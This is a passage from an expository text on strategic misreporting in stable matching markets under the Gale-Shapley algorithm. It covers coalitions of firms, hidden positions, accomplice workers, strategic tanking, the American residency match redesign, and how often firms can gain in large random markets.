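Since g is honest and ends up with u in the new run, v cannot have proposed to g there. She must have ended up with a firm h that she prefers to g. But she did propose to g in the honest run, so h had already rejected her. Firm h therefore rejected v in the honest run and gets her in the new one, just as g did with u, and h's rejection came earlier. Repeating the argument gives an endless series of ever earlier rejections, which is impossible in a finite run. So no worker is better off.

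It follows that no firm is worse off. If an honest firm were worse off, its old worker could not have proposed to it in the new run, because it would have kept her or someone better. She must then have been matched with a firm she prefers to it, but we have just seen that no worker gets a firm she prefers to her old one.

Mandal adds that when everyone who misreports gains, the misreports do not change who is left without a partner. A firm that would have an empty position if everyone reported truthfully therefore cannot gain from such misreports.

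### Firms that lie together

Shen, Tang and Deng prove in *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm* that if any set of firms truncate their lists at the same time, each just below its best stable partner, they all get those partners. As with a single firm, the rural hospitals theorem guarantees each of these firms a worker, and every worker left on its list is at least as good as its best stable partner. The firm can't get anyone better than that partner, because the resulting matching is stable for the true lists.

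These truncations form a *strong equilibrium* among the misreporting firms, which means that no subset of them could change their lists again and all get someone better. Gale and Sotomayor had shown that if all the firms truncate in this way, the worker-proposing procedure produces the firm-optimal matching.

A group can sometimes do more for one of its members than that member could do alone. Gonczarowski and Friedgut give an example with four workers and four firms, shown here with the parts of the lists that don't matter filled in:

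| Worker | Preference list | Firm | True list | False list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f3, f2, f4 | f1 | w3, w1, w2, w4 | w3, w4, w1, w2 |
| w2 | f2, f3, f1, f4 | f2 | w3, w1, w2, w4 | w1, w3, w2, w4 |
| w3 | f3, f2, f1, f4 | f3 | w2, w1, w3, w4 | |
| w4 | f1, f4, f2, f3 | f4 | w1, w2, w3, w4 | |

If everyone is honest, each worker goes to the firm with her own number. Now suppose f1 and f2 submit their false lists. Firm f1 rejects w1 for w4, which starts a long chain:

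1. Worker w1 proposes to f3, which drops w3.
2. Worker w3 proposes to f2, which drops w2.
3. Worker w2 proposes to f3, which drops w1.
4. Worker w1 proposes to f2, which drops w3.
5. Worker w3 proposes to f1, which drops w4.
6. Worker w4 proposes to f4 and stays there.

Firm f1 now gets its first choice instead of its second, and f2 gets its second instead of its third. Firm f3, which reported its list truthfully, gets its first choice instead of its third.

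Worker w3 is not a stable partner of f1, so f1 could not get her by misreporting on its own. It needs f2 to turn her away, even though f2 ranks her first. The resulting matching is unstable, because w3 and f2 prefer each other to their assigned partners. Firm f2 is therefore tempted to break the agreement. If it submits its true list while f1 still lies, f2 gets w3 and f1 is left with w4, its last choice.

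A theorem by Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, which Shen and colleagues use in their proof, limits such schemes. If a group of firms and workers lies, at least one member gets a partner no better than the best it could have in a stable matching for the true lists. In the example, f1 gets a worker it prefers to its best stable partner, but f2 does not. f2 could have got w3 without help by listing only her, so it needs f1 only if the rules require complete lists.

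Firms find it harder to cooperate when their lists must be complete. Shen, Deng and Tang (2015) studied this case in *Coalitional Permutation Manipulations in the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* because of university admissions in China. A national exam gave all universities the same ranking of applicants, but some top universities could also hold their own exams and award extra points. This let them move applicants up their lists but not remove anyone. From 2010 these universities formed leagues that held exams together. Tsinghua University and Peking University each led one of the two most influential leagues. Fudan and Nankai left the Peking league in 2012, both saying they could not recruit the students they wanted.

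In the model, where each university has a single place, members of a league can end up worse off if each chooses the reordering that would be best for it alone. Shen, Deng and Tang found a fast method for coordinating them. Each member moves at most one applicant up its list, and no member loses. Any other stable matching that the league could reach by reordering, if it is better for some members, is worse for others. The lists form a Nash equilibrium, so no member can gain by changing only its own list.

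Finding reorderings that make *every* member strictly better off is much harder. Shen, Deng and Tang prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. If taking part in a league takes time or money, and each member needs a real gain to join, a large league may be unable to work out a suitable plan.

In 2015 the education ministry pressed the leagues to dissolve because it believed they were unfair to other universities, and Shen, Deng and Tang see their results as support for that view. Gonczarowski and Friedgut's theorem suggests that the lies harm students rather than other universities, because if no league member loses by lying, no outside university gets a worse student than before. Outsiders may still fall behind league members, who choose lies that suit themselves.

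### What happens when every firm lies as well as it can

Suppose all the workers report truthfully, which is in their interest, and each firm submits the list that is best for it given what the others submit. These lists form an equilibrium. Roth (1984), in *Misrepresentation and Stability in the Marriage Problem*, proved that the resulting matching is stable for the true lists as well as the submitted ones, even if firms misreport.

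If workers report truthfully and the firms' lists are in equilibrium, no worker and firm truly prefer each other to their matches. Suppose some worker w and firm f did. Since w is honest, she must have proposed to f before her final match, and f must have rejected her. If f instead moved her to the top of its list, the algorithm would run the same way up to her proposal, and f would then hold her to the end. Firm f would gain by changing its list, so the lists were not in equilibrium.

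Conversely, any matching M that is stable for the true lists can result from an equilibrium in which the workers are honest. Suppose each firm lists only the worker it has in M, or nobody if it has none. Every worker then proposes down her list until she reaches her firm in M, the only one that will take her. No firm can get a worker it prefers by changing its list. Since M is stable, any such worker prefers her own match to this firm, so she reaches her match first and stays there. With honest workers, the equilibrium results are therefore exactly the truly stable matchings.

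In the first example, the worker-optimal matching results if f1 lists only w3, f2 only w1 and f3 only w2. Neither f1 nor f2 can improve on this alone. If f1 lists only w1 instead, it rejects w3. But f2 also rejects w3 and keeps w1, so f1 gets nobody. If f1 switches to w1 and f2 switches to w3 at the same time, both get their first choice. So the theory doesn't determine whether the firms end up with their best stable partners or their worst.

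If workers may also submit false lists, equilibrium rules out even fewer matchings. Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *On the Gale-Shapley Algorithm for Stable Matchings*, cite a result by Alcalde and Sönmez that *every* matching in which nobody has an unacceptable partner is then an equilibrium result. Everyone lists only their partner in that matching, and nobody can gain by listing anyone else, because nobody else lists them. In the first example, all 34 possible matchings qualify, including the one in which nobody has a partner.

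Bailey and Tovey argue that people don't behave like this. A worker would hardly say that her least favourite firm was the only one she would accept if she gained nothing by it. They therefore assume that participants are *minimally dishonest*, meaning that nobody tells a bigger lie if a smaller one would get them at least as good a result. They measure the size of a lie by the number of pairs that a list puts in the wrong order, with "no partner" as one of the items ranked. Under this assumption, every equilibrium gives the firm-optimal matching, even though the workers propose.

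The first example shows why the worker-optimal equilibrium disappears. Firm f1 lists only w3 but would still get her if it reported its full true list, so it switches to the full list. Firms f2 and f3 can do the same. But once everyone reports truthfully, f1 can gain by misreporting, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium either.

In one equilibrium that survives, f1 submits w1, w2, w3 and everyone else reports truthfully. This lie reverses one pair in f1's true ranking, whereas listing only w1 reverses two, because it moves "no partner" above both w3 and w2. Firm f2 gets its first choice without lying.

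The general proof is similar. Workers report truthfully because they cannot gain by lying. Each firm truthfully ranks the workers it likes at least as much as its match, and the resulting matching is stable for the true lists. The submitted lists can have only one stable matching, since otherwise some firm could gain by truncating its list. The true firm-optimal matching is also stable for the submitted lists, because it gives every firm a worker from the truthfully ranked part of its list, so the procedure must produce it.

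This result gives a single prediction, which Gale and Sotomayor had failed to find. They had hoped that every strong equilibrium would give the firm-optimal matching, but they found counterexamples. The prediction depends on firms knowing a lot about others' preferences. Bailey and Tovey assume that all participants know one another's true preferences, and f1's lie in the first example works only because w3's second choice is f2.

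## What changes when firms hire several workers or influence how workers rank them?

A firm with one position cannot get a worker it prefers to its best stable partner just by misreporting its preferences, so it cannot gain from misreporting when the market has only one stable matching. This limit does not apply to firms with several positions. A firm of any size may also be able to change how workers rank firms instead of misreporting its own preferences.

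### Responsive preferences

A clearinghouse asks a firm with several positions to rank individual workers and say how many it wants to hire, but the firm cares about the whole group it gets. Economists usually connect the firm's ranking of workers to its preferences over groups by assuming that it has *responsive preferences*. If two groups differ by one worker, such a firm prefers the group with the worker it ranks higher, and it prefers an acceptable worker to an empty position. Suppose a firm has two positions and ranks four workers, from best to worst, as w1, w2, w3, w4. It must prefer the pair w1 and w4 to w3 and w4, but it may rank w1 and w4 either above or below w2 and w3.

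The algorithm hardly changes when a firm has two positions, since the firm holds its two best proposers instead of one. Workers still do best by reporting their preferences truthfully. To see why, we can split the firm into two copies, each with one position and the same ranking, and have every worker who lists the firm list both copies consecutively. The stable matchings of the split market correspond exactly to those of the original. Each worker is still one participant with one list, so the theorem for workers still applies.

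Several economists thought this device also carried over the results about firms. Roth (1985) admits making an "incautious comment" to this effect and describes a market where it is false.

### A firm that gains although only one matching is stable

Firm f1 has two positions, and f2 and f3 have one each:

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f3, f1, f2 | f1 (two positions) | w1, w2, w3, w4 |
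| w2 | f2, f1, f3 | f2 | w1, w2, w3, w4 |
| w3 | f1, f3, f2 | f3 | w3, w1, w2, w4 |
| w4 | f1, f2, f3 | | |

If everyone reports truthfully and the workers propose, w1 goes to f3, w2 to f2, and w3 and w4 to f1. No firm has more proposals than positions, so the procedure stops after one round and f1 gets the two workers it likes least. If f1 instead lists only w1 and w4, it rejects w3, who then proposes to f3, which drops w1 to take her. Then w1 proposes to f1, which ends up with w1 and w4.

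When each firm has one position, letting the firms propose makes honesty best for them. Here it makes no difference:

| Round | f1 reports w1, w2, w3, w4 | f1 lists only w1 and w4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 makes offers to w1 and w2, f2 to w1, and f3 to w3; w1 rejects f2 | f1 makes offers to w1 and w4, f2 to w1, and f3 to w3; w1 rejects f2 |
| 2 | f2 makes an offer to w2, who drops f1 | f2 makes an offer to w2, who holds it |
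| 3 | f1 makes an offer to w3, who drops f3 | |
| 4 | f3 makes an offer to w1, who drops f1 | |
| 5 | f1 makes an offer to w4, who holds it | |

Both versions of the procedure give f1 the pair w3 and w4 if it is honest, and w1 and w4 if it lies. The true lists and the false lists therefore each have only one stable matching, so f1 gains by this lie under every stable mechanism.

When f1 reports honestly, its own offer to w3 makes it lose w1, because w3 gives up f3 and f3 then turns to w1. In the split market, one copy of f1 gets w1 instead of w3 when f1 lies, while the other copy gets w4 either way. The theorem about joint lies rules out only those from which every liar gains, so it doesn't rule out this one, from which only one copy gains. The theorem does imply that no list can get f1 a pair without w4, since any such pair would improve both copies. The best pair f1 can get is therefore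 w1 and w4.

This matching is not stable for the true lists, because f1 prefers w3 to w4 and w3 prefers f1 to f3. But if f1 tried to hire w3 after the match, f3 would have an opening, and w1 would leave f1 to take it.

Roth used a different lie, in which f1 lists only w2 and w4. It gets both, while f2 gets w1 and f3 gets w3. Every firm prefers this matching to the firm-optimal stable matching. There is no matching that all the workers prefer to the worker-optimal stable matching.

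### Hiding positions

A firm can also lie about how many workers it wants. Sönmez (1997), in *Manipulation via capacities in two-sided matching markets*, proved that no stable mechanism removes every incentive to under-report positions. Kojima and Pathak (2009), in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets*, give an example with five workers:

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
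|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2, f1 | f1 (three positions) | w1, w2, w3, w4, w5 |
| w2, w3, w4 and w5 | f1, f2 | f2 (one position) | w3, w2, w1, w4, w5 |

If f1 truthfully reports all three positions, it gets w2, w3 and w4, and f2 gets w1. If f1 reports only one position, it keeps w2 and rejects w3, who proposes to f2 and displaces w1. Worker w1 then proposes to f1 and displaces w2. Firm f1 now has its favourite worker, w1, instead of the other three, which is a gain only if it prefers w1 to w2, w3 and w4 together. Responsive preferences allow this but don't require it. Under either report, the firm-proposing version produces the same matching as the worker-proposing version.

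A better lie for firm f1 is to report three positions but leave w3 off its list. It then gets w1, w2 and w4, which every firm with responsive preferences and this ranking would prefer to w2, w3 and w4. Under-reporting positions matters more where a firm can't choose its ranking. *Incentives in matching markets* (Bonkoungou and Nesterov, 2023) treats New York's high schools as such a case, because an applicant's address and siblings determined how a school ranked them.

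The lie also becomes more attractive if a firm can fill its hidden positions later. In the example, w2, w4 and w5 have no job after f1's false report, so f1 could hire w2 and w4 outside the match and have w1 as well. Kojima and Pathak quote a New York official who said that a school with room for 100 new pupils might declare 40 seats and fill the other 60 outside the process. He was talking about the city's earlier, unstable mechanism, so the remark is evidence that schools will hide seats, but not that they do so under deferred acceptance.

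When workers propose, a firm gains nothing by hiding a position that would have stayed empty. A firm that ends up with a vacancy never had more acceptable proposers than positions, so it rejected no acceptable worker, and hiding the vacancy would have changed nothing. *Manipulation via capacities revisited* (2010) uses this property, together with a condition about truncated lists, to single out the worker-proposing version among stable mechanisms.

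When the firms propose, a firm can gain by hiding an empty position. In Roth's market without w4, a truthful f1 makes the same offers as before, loses w1 and w2, and ends up with w3 and a vacancy. If f1 reports one position, it makes an offer only to w1. Worker w3 then stays with f3, so f3 never makes w1 an offer, and f1 keeps w1, its first choice.

### A case for letting the firms propose

Neither version ensures that firms report their preferences truthfully, so it isn't obvious that workers should propose. In *Robust Design in Monotonic Matching Markets*, Ehlers and Massó (2018) argue for the firm-proposing version in markets where vacancies harm firms. A hospital with too few doctors may be unable to offer a full service, and a school's funding may depend on its enrolment. Ehlers and Massó assume that a firm always prefers more acceptable workers to fewer, up to its number of positions,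 and otherwise has responsive preferences.

Such a firm risks a vacancy if it removes workers from its list. Afacan (2013) found that it can't fill more positions under a stable mechanism by misreporting its preferences. The question is whether misreporting can get it better workers without risking a vacancy.

Suppose f1 doesn't know whether it is in Roth's market or in a calmer one, where w1 and w3 accept only f1, w2 and f2 accept only each other, and w4 and f3 accept only each other. Its own ranking and two positions are the same in both. Its results are:

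| List f1 submits | Who proposes | Result in Roth's market | Result in the calmer market |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3, w4 (the truth) | either side | w3 and w4 | w1 and w3 |
| w1, w2, w4 | either side | w1 and w4 | w1 and a vacancy |
| w1, w2, w4, w3 | workers | w3 and w4 | w1 and w3 |
| w1, w2, w4, w3 | firms | w1 and w4 | w1 and w3 |

When the workers propose, f1 can gain in Roth's market only by refusing w3, but it then loses a worker if the actual market is the other one. Ehlers and Massó show that honesty is an equilibrium as long as the probability of Roth's market is below one half. Above that, a firm that strongly values hiring w1 together with a colleague may prefer to lie. When the firms propose, f1 can move w3 to the bottom of its list instead of removing her. This helps f1 in one market and never hurts it in the other, so honesty is not an equilibrium at any probability.

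Ehlers and Massó prove that this holds generally for the firm-proposing version. If honesty is an equilibrium when participants are unsure which market they are in, it would also be an equilibrium in every market they think possible if they knew they were in it, so the exact probabilities don't matter. This is because a firm with a useful lie in one possible market can adapt it so that, by some standard consistent with its ranking, the lie improves its chances there without reducing them in the other markets.

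This argument concerns the robustness of honest equilibria and doesn't imply that firms lie less when they propose. In the example, an office that wants honest reports and thinks the calmer market more likely should let the workers propose. Ehlers and Massó prove that under any stable mechanism, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if every market the participants think possible has exactly one stable matching.

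Bonkoungou and Nesterov count the workers and firms that could gain by lying when everyone else is honest. They prove that no stable mechanism ever has a lower total than worker-proposing deferred acceptance, whether firms can misreport both their rankings and their number of positions or only their number of positions. But if firms can misreport their rankings, no stable mechanism has more *firms* that could gain than the worker-proposing version. Bonkoungou and Nesterov concede that the total is a somewhat arbitrary measure, because workers and firms may differ in their ability to manipulate the match.

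### Accomplices among the workers

From here on, each firm again has one position. In the second example, w3 helped two other workers by moving f1 down her list. A worker can help a firm by moving a firm *up* her list. Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020), in *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, study such lies in markets where everyone must submit a complete list. Here is one of their examples:

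| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f3, f2, f1, f4 | f1 | w4, w3, w1, w2 |
| w2 | f1, f4, f2, f3 | f2 | w4, w3, w2, w1 |
| w3 | f2, f4, f1, f3 | f3 | w3, w1, w2, w4 |
| w4 | f2, f1, f3, f4 | f4 | w2, w1, w3, w4 |

If everyone is honest, f1 gets only one proposal, from w2, its last choice. It has to hold her however it orders its list. Now suppose w1 does f1 a favour and puts it first:

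1. Workers w1 and w2 propose to f1, which rejects w2. Workers w3 and w4 propose to f2, which rejects w3.
2. Workers w2 and w3 propose to f4, which rejects w3.
3. Worker w3 proposes to f1, which drops w1.
4. Worker w1 proposes to f3, where she would have been anyway.

Firm f1 has moved from its fourth choice to its second, and the lie has left w1 no worse off. But the lie has moved w2 from her first choice to her second, and w3 from her second to her third.

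Hosseini and colleagues prove that the accomplice never needs to do more than move one firm up her list, so a few trial runs are enough to find her best lie. If she must keep her own job, some best lie produces a matching that is stable for the true lists. The firm therefore gets nobody better than its best stable partner, and it can do as well without her help if it may truncate its list. In this example, firm f1 could have got w3 by refusing w2.

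An accomplice can do more for the firm if she accepts a worse job. Suppose w1 and f3 rank each other first, and w2 ranks f2 first and f1 second. Firm f2 ranks w1 first and w2 second, while f1 ranks w2 first. In every stable matching, w1 is at f3 and w2 is at f2. If w1 falsely ranks f2 first, she gets that job and w2 goes to f1, which could not hire her in any stable matching. Worker w1 and firm f3 now form a blocking pair. Hosseini and colleagues prove that every blocking pair after a lie of this kind includes the accomplice, so the matching lasts as long as she is willing to keep the worse job.

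A firm and its accomplice can also lie together. *Two for One & One for All* (Hosseini, Umar and Vaish, 2022) gives an example in which a firm has only one proposer, and no worker can help it by lying alone without losing her own job. But if the accomplice also proposes to the firm, it can falsely rank her above the other worker, hold her proposal and reject the other worker. That rejection starts a chain of proposals that ends with the firm's first choice proposing to it, and the accomplice returns to the job she would have had.

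### Firms that make themselves less attractive

A firm may not need an accomplice if it can make itself less attractive to a worker. In the same paper, Hosseini and colleagues mention schools that raise fees to discourage some applicants and employers that ask freelancers for extra identity documents. In *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets*, Bailey (2026) calls a firm's attempts to lower itself in chosen workers' rankings *strategic tanking*. The firm and the workers all report their preferences truthfully, but the firm has changed what the workers prefer.

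In Gale and Shapley's two-by-two market, when everyone reports honestly, w1 matches with f1 and w2 with f2, although each firm prefers the other's worker. If f1 makes a bad impression on w1, she ranks f2 first. Both workers then propose to f2, which keeps w1 and rejects w2, who then proposes to f1. Firm f1 gets its first choice, which it could not have done by reordering its own list.

Bailey studies markets with equal numbers of workers and firms, all acceptable to one another. Suppose a firm f picks one of its stable partners, t, as a target and sinks to the bottom of the list of every worker it ranks below t. Bailey proves that the stable matchings that remain are exactly the original ones in which f gets t or someone better. These are also the matchings that remain if f truncates its list just below t. The proof has three steps:

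1. A stable matching that gives f at least t stays stable. The only workers whose lists have changed are matched with other firms, and f has become less attractive to them, so they have no new reason to leave.
2. No stable matching for the new lists gives f a worker below t. Suppose the worker-optimal one gave it such a worker, x. She now ranks f last, but by step 1 there is a stable matching that pairs f with t and gives x another firm, which she prefers. So the first matching was not worker-optimal. The worker-optimal matching must therefore give f at least t, and since it is the worst stable matching for f, all the others do too.
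3. Every stable matching for the new lists was already stable for the old ones. Restoring the old lists makes f more attractive only to workers below t, and f doesn't want any of them.

In the first example, f1 ranks w1, w3, w2 and gets w3 if everyone reports truthfully. If w2 and w3 instead rank f1 last, w2 proposes to f3, while w1 and w3 both propose to f2, which keeps w3. Then w1 goes to f1. The result is the same as when f1 lists only w1.

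A firm that tanks, or makes itself less attractive to workers, can't get anyone better than its best stable partner by doing so alone, however it tanks. The same limit applies to workers who tank. When workers propose, each already gets her best stable partner, so she can't gain by tanking. Firms can gain by tanking in any market with at least two stable matchings.

Tanking that doesn't follow a cutoff can have worse effects. Bailey gives this market:

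| Worker | Original list | List after f2 tanks | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f3, f2, f1 | f3, f2, f1 | f1 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f3 | f1, f2, f3 | f2 | w3, w1, w2 |
| w3 | f1, f2, f3 | f1, f3, f2 | f3 | w3, w2, w1 |

With the original lists, every worker gets her first choice and every firm gets its last. Firm f2 then falls below f1 in w2's ranking and below f3 in w3's. Workers w2 and w3 now both propose to f1, which rejects w3. She goes to f3 and displaces w1, who goes to f2. Firm f2 now gets its second choice instead of its third.

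The new lists have only one stable matching, so no firm can gain by tanking further, and Bailey calls this an equilibrium. But under the original preferences, w3 prefers f2 to f3, and f2 prefers w3 to w1. If w3 later forgets her bad impression of f2, the two will want to leave their partners for each other.

This equilibrium depends on f2 being unable to move back up w3's list after tanking, which can only move a firm down. If f2 had kept its original place there, it could have got w3, its first choice, by tanking to the bottom of w1's and w2's lists. Bailey proves that if firms use only cutoffs and workers don't tank, every equilibrium gives the firm-optimal stable matching for the original lists. Without that restriction, the possible equilibrium results depend on the firms' rankings. If the firms all have different first choices, each must get its first choice. If they all rank the workers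 in the same order, any matching that gives everyone a partner can be an equilibrium result.

As with ordinary lies by firms, when a firm tanks and isn't worse off, no other firm is worse off either. With n firms, a series of profitable tanking moves must therefore end after at most n(n − 1) steps, since each one gives at least one firm a partner it ranks higher and harms no other firm. The process may never end if firms instead keep changing their submitted lists. In Bailey's example with three workers and three firms, two firms take turns submitting their best lies and return to where they started.

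Nobody has tested whether employers deliberately make a bad impression on applicants. Bailey cites experiments by Kowalski and Leary in which people presented themselves less favourably when appearing well adjusted would have brought them an unpleasant task. In a 2024 survey by the National Resident Matching Program, applicants often named their interview-day experience as a factor in how they ranked hospitals. Hospitals could therefore use interviews to put an applicant off, but the survey doesn't show that any hospital has done so. A hospital would also need to know a lot about everyone's preferences to choose the right applicants to discourage, and Bailey assumes that it knows them all.

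## How often is there anything for a firm to gain?

When everyone else is honest, a firm with one position can gain by lying only if it has at least two stable partners. Anyone who has all the lists can count such firms by running the worker-proposing and firm-proposing versions of the procedure and seeing which firms get a different worker. In the first example, two of the three firms get different workers. In larger markets the share can be close to zero or close to 100%, depending mainly on how long the lists are and whether the two sides are the same size.

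### The American residency match

In the mid-1990s many American medical students suspected that the residency match favoured hospitals and that applicants could do better by "gaming" their lists. The match still used an algorithm in which hospitals did most of the proposing. Student groups and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group asked for a change, and in the autumn of 1995 the match's board commissioned an applicant-proposing algorithm and a comparison with the existing one. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) reports the results. Here the applicants are the workers and the hospitals' residency programmes are the firms.

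They ran both algorithms on the lists that participants submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Between 20,000 and 25,000 applicants and more than 3,000 programmes submitted lists each year.

| Number of participants | 1987 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants whose match depends on the algorithm | 20 | 16 | 20 | 14 | 21 |
| Programmes whose match depends on the algorithm | 20 | 15 | 23 | 15 | 19 |
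| Applicants who might gain by truncating, old algorithm | 12 | 22 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Applicants who might gain by truncating, new algorithm | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Programmes that might gain by truncating, old algorithm | 15 | 12 | 15 | 23 | 14 |
| Programmes that might gain by truncating, new algorithm | 27 | 28 | 27 | 36 | 18 |

The choice of algorithm affected about one applicant in 1,000 and one programme in 200. In a simple market, no applicant could gain by misreporting preferences under the new algorithm. The few exceptions are possible because about 4% of applicants took part as couples, and others needed a first-year job to go with a second-year one.

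The last four rows are upper limits. Testing each participant separately would have taken too many runs, so Roth and Peranson truncated everybody's list on one side at once, just above the match each had received. They then restored the lists of those whose matches had not improved, ran the algorithm again, and repeated this until the number with better matches stopped falling. For programmes in 1995 under the new algorithm, the first run left 1,541 of 3,444 truncating programmes better off, the second 790, the third 431, and the last 36. Some of those 36 were still benefiting from each other's truncations, and a further test on half of them brought the estimate down to 22.

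Roth and Peranson also looked for programmes that could get better workers by hiding positions. With applicants proposing, they found at most 32 in any year. But the only false rankings they tested were truncations, and the average programme had about six positions. To gain, a firm with several positions sometimes needs to drop a worker from the middle of its list, as f1 did in Roth's two-position market, and the test would have missed this.

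The separate match for thoracic surgeons gives a cleaner check, because it had no couples or linked positions. It filled between 79 and 140 positions a year in the five years that Roth and Peranson studied. Three of those years had only one stable matching. In each of the other two years, two programmes could have gained by truncating their preference lists when applicants proposed.

Because the change affected so few people, the argument over the algorithm depended on how much it would matter to each of them. An applicant may care a great deal whether she lives in Seattle or Miami, while a programme may hardly be able to tell its 7th choice from its 17th. The board voted unanimously for the applicant-proposing version in May 1997, and the first match under it took place in March 1998. By 2007, according to Roth, more than three dozen other labour market clearinghouses had adopted the same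 algorithm.

### Why short lists leave little to gain

These counts rely on the submitted lists being true. If the programmes had been strategically truncating their lists, the submitted lists could have had only one stable matching even though the true lists had many. Roth and Peranson therefore simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences. Each market had n workers and n single-position firms, and all the rankings were random and independent.

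When everyone ranked everyone, more than 90% of the workers had more than one stable partner once n reached 1,000. When each worker listed only 15 firms and n was above 10,000, fewer than 0.1% had more than one, about the same share as in the real match. Applicants there list few programmes because they can attend only so many interviews and because the match charges extra for listing more than 15. Real participants also tend to agree about who is desirable, which further reduces the number of stable matchings.

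Roth and Peranson conjectured that for any fixed list length the share goes to zero as the market grows. In 2005 Immorlica and Mahdian, in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability*, proved it. Their proof follows the chain of rejections that a firm's refusal sets off. Let the workers propose until the procedure stops, and then let firm g dismiss the worker it holds. She proposes to the next firm on her list, which may drop somebody else, and so on. The chain can end in three ways:

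- A worker whom g prefers to everyone it has held so far proposes to g. She is its next stable partner.
- A worker proposes to a firm with an empty position, which takes her.
- A worker reaches the end of her list.

Firm g gains only if the chain ends in the first way. Short lists make the second way far more likely because they leave many positions empty. Suppose there are 1,000 workers and 1,000 firms, each worker lists three firms at random, and every firm is willing to hire any worker. A given firm is on nobody's list with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 50 firms never receive a proposal.

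We can imagine that a worker draws the next name on her list only when she needs it. Each time a worker in the chain draws a name, g is no more likely to come up than any one of the 50 empty firms, so the chance that g comes up before any of them is at most 1 in 51. With a million workers and firms, about 50,000 firms are on nobody's list, and the chance falls to about 1 in 50,000. The expected number of firms with several stable partners therefore stays around 20 or below, however large the market is.

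The theorem's exact bound is e^(k+1) + k² firms, where k is the length of a worker's list. For k = 3 that is about 64 firms. For k = 15 it is almost nine million, far more than the whole residency match. The small numbers found for the match therefore rest on the data and simulations, not on this bound.

Immorlica and Mahdian also allow some firms to be more popular than others. Workers then draw names from a common distribution that favours the popular firms, and the proof counts only the empty firms that are at least as popular as g. There may be no such firms when g is very popular, so the proof treats the most popular firms as if all of them could gain, and shows that their share of the market tends to zero as n grows. This share is 16k/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, so it shrinks very slowly. With three firms on each list, the bound is below 1 only when n exceeds e⁴⁸, which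 is more than 10²⁰.

The result can fail if the firms on a worker's list are not chosen independently. Suppose each town has two firms, and every worker picks a town at random and lists only its two firms, in random order. In each town, one firm ranks the workers from 1 to n and the other ranks them from n to 1. However large this market is, at least 1/(8e) of the firms, or about 4.6%, have several stable partners. A chain of rejections can't leave the town where it starts, so empty positions in other towns can't end it.

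Under the conditions of the theorem, a firm that expects the others to be honest will almost always do best by being honest too. Honesty is still not quite safe for firms, because a rare gain from lying can be large. A firm with 1,000 workers on its list might move up by hundreds of places, whereas a worker with three firms on hers can move up by two at most. Immorlica and Mahdian prove that if participants know only the distribution of the others' lists, universal honesty is close to an equilibrium when the *firms* propose, since only the workers could then gain by lying.

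### Large markets with several positions per firm

Firms with several positions can sometimes gain by misreporting even when there is only one stable matching, so counting stable partners isn't enough to rule out a gain. Kojima and Pathak proved a similar result for these firms. If everyone else is honest, the expected share of firms that can gain by misreporting their rankings, their number of positions or both goes to zero as the number of firms grows.

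They assume that workers draw short lists at random from a common distribution, as in Immorlica and Mahdian's model. They also assume that each firm has at most some fixed number of positions, that the number of workers grows at most in proportion to the number of firms, and that every firm prefers any worker to a vacancy. The proof again uses chains of rejections. A firm can achieve anything a false report would achieve by just leaving some workers off its list, and this helps only if one of the resulting chains leads another worker to apply to that firm.

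The vanishing share of firms that can gain could still include the few most popular ones. To show that truthful reporting by everyone is close to an equilibrium, Kojima and Pathak therefore also assume that the market is *thick*, meaning that the number of fairly popular firms with spare positions keeps growing. Chains that start at a popular firm then usually end at one of these firms.

### Long lists and equal numbers

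Firms have far more to gain if everyone ranks everyone and the two sides are equal in number. With 1,000 workers and 1,000 firms that rank each other at random, the worker-proposing procedure stops when the last firm gets its first proposal. If each proposal goes to a random firm, this takes about 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 7,500 proposals, just as it would take about 7,500 random cards to complete a set of 1,000. Workers therefore get about their seventh choice on average. Each firm picks from only about seven proposals, so its worker is on average about 145th on its list.

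According to *Optimal Truncation in Matching Markets* (Coles and Shorrer, 2013), when n is large, the proposing side gets an average rank of about ln n and the receiving side about n/ln n. With n = 1,000, firms would get about their seventh choice on average if they proposed, instead of their 145th.

The chain of rejections explains the gap. In this market no firm has an empty position after the workers have proposed. If g dismisses its worker, the chain can end only when g accepts somebody or when a worker has tried all 1,000 firms, and workers rarely get that far. Proposals keep coming back to g until one is from a worker it prefers to the one it dismissed.

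Adding a single participant to one side almost removes the gap, as Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno showed in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (2017). The smaller side then does well and the larger side badly, whichever side proposes. For about 1,000 on each side, the formulas give roughly these average ranks for those who find a partner:

| Workers | Firms | Workers' average rank, workers propose | Workers' average rank, firms propose | Firms' average rank, workers propose | Firms' average rank, firms propose |
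|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 145 | 145 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 7 | 7 | 145 | 145 |
| 1,001 | 1,000 | 145 | 145 | 7 | 7 |

With an extra firm, one firm is always empty, and a chain that starts at g stops if it reaches that firm. The next proposal is as likely to go to g as to the empty firm. But the empty firm accepts the first worker who proposes, while g has already chosen from several workers and rejects most new ones, so the chain usually ends at the empty firm.

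With an extra worker, the proposals continue until some worker has proposed to every firm. By then each firm has picked from well over a hundred proposals and has somebody near the top of its list, so it can gain little by refusing a proposal. In both unbalanced markets, the share of participants with several stable partners goes to zero as the market grows, even though the lists are complete. Few real markets have exactly as many workers as firms, so the large gap in the first row is a special case.

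### How far to cut a list without knowing the others

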